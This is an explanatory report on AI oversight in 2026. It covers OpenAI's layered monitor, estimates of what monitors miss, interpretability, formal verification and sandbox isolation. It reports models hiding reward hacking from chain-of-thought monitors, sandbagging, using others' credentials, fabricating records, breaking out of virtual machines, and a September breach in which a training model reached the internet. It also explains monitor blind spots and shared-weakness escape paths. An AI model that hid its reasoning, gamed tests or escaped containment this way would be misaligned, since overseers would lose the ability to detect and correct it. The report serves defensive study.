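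GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend in 2026. It can do more without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over what its written reasoning contains. In the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warns that if future models show similar declines in monitorability, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic found a related change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

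OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and denies that it trained directly on the reasoning or that design changes were responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that capability explains all of it, since the decline was larger than the trend across earlier models would predict. The cause matters because a developer can reverse a mistake in training or design, but if monitorability falls simply because models become more capable, the only remedies are to stop making them more capable or to find another method.

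Monitors that read a model's actions as well as its reasoning have been more robust. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads both, and an agent cannot delete a database without issuing the command. Reading actions helps most with destructive acts and much less when the misbehaviour is an omission. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its poor answers look the same whether or not it could have done better.

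### OpenAI's layered monitor

OpenAI's monitoring system, which the company described on 29 October 2026, starts with cheap checks and spends more on cases that look suspicious. Having a strong model read everything another strong model does would be very expensive. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system's four layers.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines | What happens next |
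|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, along with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1 | A reviewer model | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Signs of deception, unauthorised action or manipulated tests go to layer 2 |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The wider history of the case; it can also run code in a sandbox | Serious cases go to layer 3 or, for some kinds of work, directly to staff |
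| 3 | Automated investigation, then a person | Conversation records compared with network logs, system data and past incidents | Staff contain the incident; some critical alerts pause the work automatically |

OpenAI sets the probes to flag as much as possible and accepts many false alarms, since the reviewer model can dismiss them. It sends some of the most sensitive work straight to the reviewer, including reinforcement learning on frontier models and employees' use of Codex, its coding tool.

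In layer 2, one investigator looks for security incidents that need a quick response, such as an agent that has left its sandbox. Another looks for misaligned behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. If one investigator did both jobs, it would either send the security staff too many cases that aren't urgent or discard cases that might reveal a problem in training.

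High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes. The system has caught at least one real incident. In September, a model in training found a way to the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also says, based on its own replay of the Hugging Face attack, that the system would have raised an alert early in that incident.

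Monitoring is limited more by how many people can respond than by how many alerts the software can produce. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the system, reports that because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can wake staff at any hour. Alerts for most other work wait for office hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex use. The company is developing a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would protect against a slow human response, but a false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would also stop someone's work.

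Monitoring also takes substantial computing power. In August, OpenAI said its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added a similar 23%, before probes and other changes reduced the computing power needed for filtering to a small fraction of that. A similar reduction may be harder for monitoring, because recognizing an agent's misconduct can require reading hours of its earlier work.

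OpenAI says it will not pass the cost on to customers. Some customers now get a reduced version of the monitor, which can pause a conversation and show the user what it found but does not routinely refer cases to OpenAI's staff.

### How a penalty can hide the problem

Penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating in training can lead it to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

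Anyone who read only the model's written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Under the penalty, the model could earn a higher score either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Training reinforces whichever works, so a model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without intending to deceive.

Other developers have had the same problem. OpenAI had already found that agents kept exploiting flaws in their training tasks after a penalty taught them not to mention this in their reasoning. It now aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. When a monitor flags a sample during reinforcement learning, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data.

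Under this policy, training still rewards the model when it cheats and gets a high score. OpenAI knowingly accepts this so that it can continue to see what the model is doing. It can still use what it learns to repair the task that allowed cheating, or to pause the run if the problem is serious. Repairing the task removes the reason to cheat without teaching the model anything about what the monitor can see.

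Even a developer that never penalises a model's reasoning can indirectly favour models that reveal less. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that its monitors flag least often. It may have selected the version that reveals least. Using probe scores to choose between models can have the same effect. One precaution is to keep some detection methods out of all training and selection decisions, and use them only for a final check.

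### Estimating what the monitors miss

A monitor's false alarms come to light when someone investigates them. Its misses usually do not. The figure a developer most wants is recall, the share of real cases that the monitor catches:

recall = caught / (caught + missed)

Nobody knows how many cases a monitor misses in normal operation, so developers measure recall on known cases. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, according to Diario TI. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more of these cases than monitors based on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, but OpenAI had also tuned the instructions for Sol. The company did not publish the detection rates.

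Known cases are likely to be easier to detect than unknown ones, because somebody noticed every recorded incident and simulated attacks reflect what their designers could imagine. A monitor that catches 95% of known cases might catch far fewer cases of a new kind.

The random 5% sample in OpenAI's first layer can reveal some of the misconduct that the probes miss. Suppose the probes pass a million pieces of activity as harmless, and the reviewer model examines 50,000 of them and finds no misconduct. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 50,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 60 cases in the million. A larger sample would lower that limit. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises misconduct when it sees it, so the sample can't reveal misconduct that both the probes and the reviewer miss.

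Comparing the results of two separate detectors can help estimate how many cases both miss. If one finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, then the second detector has found half of the first one's cases. If it also finds half of all cases, its 30 are half of a total of 60. The two lists contain 50 different cases, so both detectors missed 10. The estimate is too low if both detectors tend to catch the same obvious cases, as a probe and a text monitor may well do.

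Developers can't see the misconduct that monitoring misses, so a fall in detected misconduct may mean that a model is behaving better or that it is hiding more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the evaluation group METR found the highest rate of cheating of any publicly tested model when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because such obvious misbehaviour suggested that more serious problems would also be noticed. It said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

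METR's warning is sound, but developers still need some way to recognise a real improvement. A fall in detected misconduct is more convincing when the monitors still catch planted cases in the same model, nobody has trained against those monitors, and methods that rely on different evidence agree. OpenAI also uses auditor agents to search for situations that lead models to misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data, for example, and OpenAI can then test whether its monitors would have caught these acts.

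### Full explanation or useful tools

For years, the more ambitious goal of interpretability was to explain a whole model in terms of its parts. Two leading teams have since moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on tasks with checkable results. This guards against errors like the one with the "God" feature, where an explanation seemed right until someone examined it closely.

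Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating internal activity into text is proving workable. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

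One reason for the change was that written reasoning had become weaker evidence. Another was the need to investigate real incidents, including the British one in July 2026. To explain why an agent attacked strangers, investigators want to know whether it thought they were part of the exercise, and its actions may not show this.

Other researchers think the ambitious goal is closer than it looked. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread early evidence of neurons that each represent many unrelated concepts. In a preliminary study of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. Some OpenAI employees called this a historic advance, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely good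 work. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi takes a middle position and warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two measure different things.

Even if the estimate is right, knowing what most parts do is far from enough to predict what the model will do. If a decision depended on 20 neuron poles, and each independently had a 90% chance of having one main function, the chance that all 20 did would be about 12%. Researchers would also have to work out how the parts interact.

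The strongest reason to keep trying for a full explanation of a model is that partial tools are much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. A probe can show that a model probably recognised a test, and a translated activation can suggest why it refused a request. To show that a model has no hidden aim, researchers would need to know that they had looked everywhere it could be, which would require something close to the full explanation. Pragmatists reply that companies are releasing models now, and that an imperfect monitor can prevent some of the harm those models would otherwise do.

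## Proving properties of AI systems mathematically

Formal verification tries to rule a problem out, which probes and audits cannot do. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody thought to try, while a test checks only one input at a time. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system, and people can get that description wrong.

### What a proof needs

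Suppose engineers want to prove that an agent running a power grid, like the one in Shah and colleagues' example, will never overload a transmission line. They need a world model, which describes the lines, their capacities and how power flows through them. They also need a specification, such as "no line ever carries more than its rated load", and a checker, a program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones.

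A power line can fail even when the proof is correct. If the world model lists a worn line at its full capacity, the agent may overload the line while still meeting the specification. The proof checker cannot catch this mistake because it checks only the logic and has no information about the real grid.

Engineers can check a proof without trusting its author, so people could safely rely on a proof written by even a misaligned model. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, and the checker can be a program short enough for experts to examine closely. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes this asymmetry as the foundation of the whole field.

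Training that rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts also rewards false proofs that get through because of a bug in the checker. ARIA expects AI systems to find such bugs and suggests verifying the checkers too.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines an AI system as "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that a verifier has derived from a world model and a safety specification. The guarantee can be a full proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should err towards including too many possible outcomes. It does not have to be a complete model of the world.

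ARIA set out in 2024 to build such a system under David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper". For example, a powerful AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid and supply evidence that the schedule is safe. The gatekeeper would let the schedule through only if the evidence passed the checker. Nobody would need to know what the AI system was trying to achieve. ARIA hoped that working examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

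The programme has since moved away from that plan. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine learning project that it had planned to award to a non-profit organisation. The interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. Those projects were meant to show a much safer way to offer AI than a general chat interface. They assumed that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, which ARIA says has proved wrong.

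In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it.

The £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027. It funds tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and uses of those tools, starting with cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Under the call for proposals, each team works in eight-week cycles. The team builds and verifies a piece of software for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the software for one week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

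ARIA's programme originally aimed to control powerful AI by checking a frontier model's outputs before they could affect the world. It now mainly tries to make software harder to attack. More secure software helps against both criminals who use AI and AI systems that attack on their own initiative, but it does not check a frontier model's outputs.

### A proof about two neurons

Engineers can aim a proof at the neural network itself, at code that a model writes, or at the software that contains the model. The network is the hardest of these, and a very small one is enough to show why. Consider

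y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Many networks use a function called ReLU in their neurons. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0.4 and 0.6, and y must never exceed 0.3.

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take:

- 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first neuron's output is at most 0.2.
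- 1 − 2x also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second neuron's output is at most 0.2.
- The sum y is therefore at most 0.4.

This limit is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The true maximum is 0.2, because the two neurons are never active together. The first is active only when x is above 0.5, and the second only when x is below 0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as if each had its own x.

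Splitting the range at 0.5 restores it. When x is between 0.4 and 0.5, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first neuron gives zero and the second gives at most 0.2. When x is between 0.5 and 0.6, the second neuron gives zero and the first gives at most 0.2. In both halves y is at most 0.2, which proves the requirement.

If y had only needed to stay below 0.5, the first calculation would have been enough. Verification tools therefore start with loose limits that are quick to compute, and split the problem only where those limits are too loose to prove the property.

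### From two neurons to a language model

A verifier has two cases to consider for each neuron whose input might be positive or negative, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Ten neurons can produce 1,024. A hundred can produce about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion per second.

The worst case is rare in practice. One split settled both neurons in the example, and over a narrow range of inputs many neurons cannot change sign. But no known method avoids this growth for every network.

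VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, is among the largest networks for which such tools have proved anything. The field's annual competition added it to its benchmarks in 2022. The proofs concern small changes to the pixels of particular images, so they do not establish that the classifier is right about images in general. At four bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 2,800 times as much space as VGG-16's.

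To prove a property, engineers must also write it as a formula, and faster computers would not remove this obstacle. For an image classifier, they can require that no pixel change below a certain size alters the label, but nobody has a comparable formula for "this answer does not help anyone build a weapon".

For networks that control machines, engineers can sometimes avoid following every possible future by finding a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. Suppose a controller is meant to hold a room at a set temperature, and d is the distance from that temperature. If engineers can show that each step at least halves d, then d² falls to a quarter or less of its previous value each time, and the temperature cannot drift away from the target. Here d² is a Lyapunov function, the classic kind of certificate.

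Finding a suitable function for a power grid by hand may be hopeless, but Ammann points out that a neural network can learn one and a small trusted program can then check it. This is a promising way to verify controllers, though it still requires a world model of the grid. It does not help with a chatbot, which has no target state to return to.

### Verified software before and after AI

Ordinary software is easier to verify than AI systems because people design it from parts with exact rules. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices). In 2009, researchers published a proof that its code matches its specification. According to ARIA, verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years.

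The US defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by red teams. However, the method was too expensive for nearly all software.

AI has very quickly reduced the effort needed to prove programs correct. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs that many AI systems now use. A June 2026 talk by the Lean project (Lean, 2026) described how the researcher Ilya Sergey verified part of the programming language Move with Claude's help. Claude did the repetitive work, such as repairing broken proofs, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies.

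Two much larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. Google DeepMind then verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). The work took four weeks, according to a Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026).

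| Software | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 9,300 lines of code | About 27 person-years |
| CompCert, a compiler for the language C | About 100,000 lines of proof | Six person-years |
| Move's borrow checker, which polices how programs share data | 39,000 lines of proof | 27 working days (estimate without AI: five to six months) |
| Signal's encryption library | 6.5 million lines of proof | Four weeks |

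The times are not strictly comparable, since the teams differed in size and an AI system may use many more lines than a person for the same argument. Still, Inc. Russia reports a case where the task stayed roughly the same. Verifying the Signal protocol once took three specialists five months, and an AI tool built by a team that included the researcher Chuyue Sun did it in half a day for less than $500.

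Both autumn projects verified compiled code, the instructions that a processor actually runs. Engineers who verify only the source code have to trust the compiler that translates it, and ARIA warns that an attacker can still operate in any layer below the verified one. To verify compiled code, DeepMind's agents first had to precisely define the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs a program. These definitions are also a world model, but they describe a machine that people designed and documented. The proof does not cover hardware flaws.

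### The specification still has to come from somewhere

AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, and Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes companies that hope to use similar techniques to verify the world's software. Mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem long before OpenAI's system solved it, but for most software, Metz notes, someone must first write down how the program should behave.

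People can easily leave a requirement out of a specification. If a programmer asks for code that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet the specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because the code has to be right in every case, not only the tested ones. This is true of mistakes in the code but not of gaps in the specification, because a program that always returns an empty list can meet an incomplete requirement in every case. A model rewarded in training for accepted proofs may well find such gaps, just as models find flaws in their training tasks.

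Cryptography suits verification partly because published standards already define what the code should do, and few other kinds of software start with such a precise document. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn a standard into a formal specification, turn the program into a mathematical model, and prove that the two agree.

In the Signal project, researchers worked with AI models to turn the app's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The team also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered copy was insecure. This test helps catch specifications that are too weak, because the altered code would have satisfied an empty requirement. It cannot show that the specifications exclude unknown kinds of bugs.

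June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security if AI also writes the specifications. Klein was the lead author of the 2009 seL4 paper. Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, said the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests, according to Inc. Russia. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but we would expect such defects when a specification covers only part of what users need.

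The warning matters more if the model might be misaligned. When the same untrusted model writes the code, the specification and the proof, the checker confirms only that the code meets the specification, so someone the developer trusts has to read the specification. Ammann accepts this and expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs.

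Reading them may become the slowest part of the work. DeepMind's agents flagged 1% of the material for people to check, but 1% of several million lines is still tens of thousands. ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that point reviewers to odd cases and hidden assumptions.

### Verifying the software around a model

Even if nobody can verify a large model, engineers can verify the much smaller programs that stand between it and the outside world. ARIA's call for proposals describes two such programs in detail.

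One target for proof is the output path that every answer, tool request or command must take. Engineers would prove that each output passes through all the required checks in the right order and that no other route exists. The proof would not cover how well the checks work, so if a classifier on the path misses malware, the malware leaves the system without violating the specification.

The other is a runtime, the software in which an agent runs, that gives out permissions as unforgeable tokens. An agent could open a file or contact a server only if it held the matching token, and a sub-agent would receive only the permissions that its parent passed on. ARIA assumes that an attacker or a bad input may turn the agent against its user, and the proof would show that even then the agent cannot exceed its permissions. seL4 already manages permissions in a similar way, but ARIA notes that the layer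 for an agent's tools, files and network connections is still missing.

Both ideas use proof where it is strongest, on small programs with exact requirements, and neither depends on understanding the model's aims. But a permission covers bad uses as well as good ones. An agent that may send email can send a phishing email, and a proof about tokens cannot distinguish phishing from legitimate email. Deciding how much access an agent should have is part of sandbox design.

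Attackers also have routes that a proof about code does not cover. ARIA excludes social engineering (tricking people), wrong settings, tampering with suppliers, and physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. For example, a model could persuade an administrator to grant it another token without violating the runtime's specification.

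### Can anyone specify harm?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) challenges more ambitious plans to prove that an AI system is safe in the physical world. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they had one, engineers could not collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

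Biology may be the hardest case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that one kind of proposal would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they cannot write a world model that predicts how a new molecule would affect the body.

"Harm" is difficult to specify even where the science is clear. The harm from dual-use knowledge depends on what the reader does with it, so a specification that forbade harmful answers would need a world model that included the reader. The specification would also have to define how much risk is acceptable and whose interests count. Ammann lists these as open problems for the social sciences as much as for mathematics.

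Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on proving properties of AI systems are fundamental, not just practical. Young shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

Proponents have a good answer to such results. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, one of them wrote that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems so that proofs are feasible. A problem that is intractable in general may be easy for a program written with the proof in mind, as the Signal and seL4 projects suggest. This works less well for a large neural network, because its weights come from training rather than from a design chosen for clarity. Another participant also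 favours writing code with proofs attached, but called the plans Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection about incomplete science that a world model can be rough as long as it errs on the safe side. To prove that a power line will not overheat, engineers can assume the hottest day on record and no wind. The real line will then be cooler than the one in the model. Such a model is loose in the same way as the limit of 0.4 in the two-neuron example, and it has the same drawback. If engineers have to assume the worst about every unknown effect of a molecule on the body, they may be unable to prove that any molecule is safe, even a harmless one.

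Ammann's plan also suggests narrower specifications. Engineers could limit the probability of one particular bad outcome, relative to the AI system doing nothing, instead of banning harm in general. They could add a monitor that compares the world model with incoming measurements, and a simple backup controller that takes over when something looks wrong. The proof would then cover the combined system, so the main controller could remain too complex to verify on its own. In the grid example, a temperature sensor on the worn line, if one had been installed, might reveal that the world model was wrong before the line failed.

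These replies are convincing for power grids, warehouses and other systems where people can measure the important quantities and agree on limits. They are much weaker for an assistant that answers questions on any subject, because no short list of quantities describes everything its users might do with the answers.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but does not consider them a substitute for other work on AI safety. A company that used only systems people can verify, in place of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive because it would have to give up products that its rivals could keep selling. The original gatekeeper plan relied on broad agreement to remove that disadvantage, but ARIA no longer expects the agreement to come in time.

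## Isolating a model and stopping it

Developers who cannot prove what a model will do can still limit what it can access and stop it when something goes wrong. Restricting its network access works equally well whether the model has a hostile goal, has made a mistake, or is following a prompt injection.

### The layers around an agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a bug in its accounting software. The company can start by giving the agent a user account that can change the accounting program's code but cannot open the payroll files or alter the computer's settings. These permissions no longer restrict the agent if a flaw in the operating system lets it act as an administrator.

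A virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer, limits the damage in that case. An agent that takes full control of the virtual machine it works in still controls only the imitation, so the real computer and the other jobs on it should be safe. In *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (2026), the programmer Brendan Long describes using both measures on a personal computer. The coding agents run without administrator rights, inside a virtual machine that has few rights of its own.

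A network boundary limits which other computers the agent can contact. Engineers enforce it outside the virtual machine, so it should hold even if the agent controls everything inside. OpenAI uses such boundaries to cut off whole research clusters (large groups of linked computers) from the internet.

Jobs inside the boundary still need support services, such as a login system and somewhere to send performance measurements. If many jobs share a service, an agent that takes over that service may be able to reach all of them. Developers therefore separate or remove these services to limit how far a break-in can spread. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised job or service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

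Logs limit what an agent can hide, though they don't prevent any action. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommended in September that records of agents' activity be kept in write-once storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Such storage also keeps employees from accidentally spoiling evidence. Investigators can still find only what the system recorded.

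The last layer is a stop control, which limits how long an agent can continue after someone decides to stop it. The control should work from outside the agent's program, since an agent that can edit the program might disable a switch inside it.

### Every connection is a possible way out

The company could make its accounting agent very safe by giving it no network, no passwords and no access to the real program. An employee would then have to copy every file in and every repair out by hand. Each tool or connection that saves the employee this work also gives the agent a way to affect something outside its isolated environment.

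Long accepts some of this risk. The agents can use the internet and hold keys to outside services such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Long restricts each key as far as possible and caps its spending, because "Claude doesn't understand the value of money". The virtual machine helps protect Long's password store, but it doesn't protect anything a key allows an agent to change. This is a reasonable compromise for someone who mainly worries about accidents and malware, but it would be a poor one for testing a model that might be trying to escape.

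Some of the riskiest connections exist to help engineers. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reduced the connections that models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for measurements, logging and logins. It then had AI agents attack these services, and the agents found flaws in almost every one that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

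Developers could remove all such connections by air-gapping the computers, which means physically separating them from the internet. This may be essential for testing the models with the strongest hacking skills, according to security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026). But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that air-gapping would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and questioned whether the added security would justify the cost, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

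The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate testing from training. A test of hacking skill may need only a small group of machines, and a company could probably afford to air-gap those. Adler's objection is stronger for training a frontier model, which takes far more hardware and many more people.

Isolation also becomes harder to maintain once people start using the model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that OpenAI's employees can give models access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on other controls. A strict training environment therefore protects people from a misaligned model only until the company puts the model to work, so the company has to find out before then whether it can trust the model.

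### How much protection layers add

Suppose an agent has to get past three layers, and each one fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same attempt is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Real layers often have something in common, such as a program that all of them use or an administrator who can switch them all off. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a shared weakness defeats all three layers at once. If s is the chance of the shared weakness and p is the chance that one layer fails, then

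chance of escape = s + (1 − s)p³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

The chance of escape is now about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than before, even though the shared weakness is ten times less likely than the failure of any single layer.

| Arrangement | Chance that all layers fail independently | Chance of a shared weakness | Overall chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, nothing in common | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
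| Three layers, shared weakness | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four layers, same shared weakness | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, rarer shared weakness | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth layer adds almost no protection if the weakness that defeats the other three defeats it too. The developer gains much more by finding out which weaknesses the existing layers share.

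If two layers both depend on the same widely used software, one flaw may be enough to defeat both. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that several popular web programs include. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

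The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the agent must beat all three layers in a single attempt. If it could keep its place after getting past a layer, 100 independent tries at each layer would give it a 63% chance of beating that layer, the same as the persistent jailbreaker had against a filter, and about a 25% chance of beating all three. If it had to start again from the beginning after every failure, 100 tries would give it only a 0.01% chance of beating all three.

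An alarm on each layer is valuable even if the layer is weak, as long as someone responds before the agent gets through the next one. Wiping the virtual machine after every job also helps, because the agent loses whatever progress it has made.

### OpenAI's offline research environment

After the July incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided which types of job could safely resume. By 18 August the company required stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model, and it had begun to remove shared services and cut accounts' permanent permissions. Many jobs were still waiting to move to the new system. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

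OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training. Many of these models will later have to browse the web for customers, so the company built what it calls an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages. Agents in it still have browsers and coding tools but may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

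The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". It intends to keep the restriction until its other safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, but it has not said how much they must improve. A model may recognise the stored web as artificial, and good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

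OpenAI continuously tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models attack it. The models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents that OpenAI has separated them from. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the models had broken out of virtual machines and found ways to communicate between agents, but had not found a route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

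That last result is encouraging, but it depends partly on the monitors. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified the fixes.

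The tests are also most informative about attackers as capable as the ones OpenAI used. A newer model may find routes that those attackers missed, so the company recommends testing with versions of the new model taken from its training run. OpenAI has reserved computing power for these tests and made them part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

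### The September 2026 breach

On 20 September, before OpenAI had completed this work, a research model in training got out of its offline environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person reviewed it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

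OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company admitting that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls.

The slow shutdown is more worrying. In August, OpenAI said that when a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September run continued for about five times that long. A written rule is a weak safeguard if employees have to work out during an incident whether the software has already applied it.

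Although the model gained only limited access, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day halt, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). IANS reported that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved, even though the training rewards had correctly penalised what it did.

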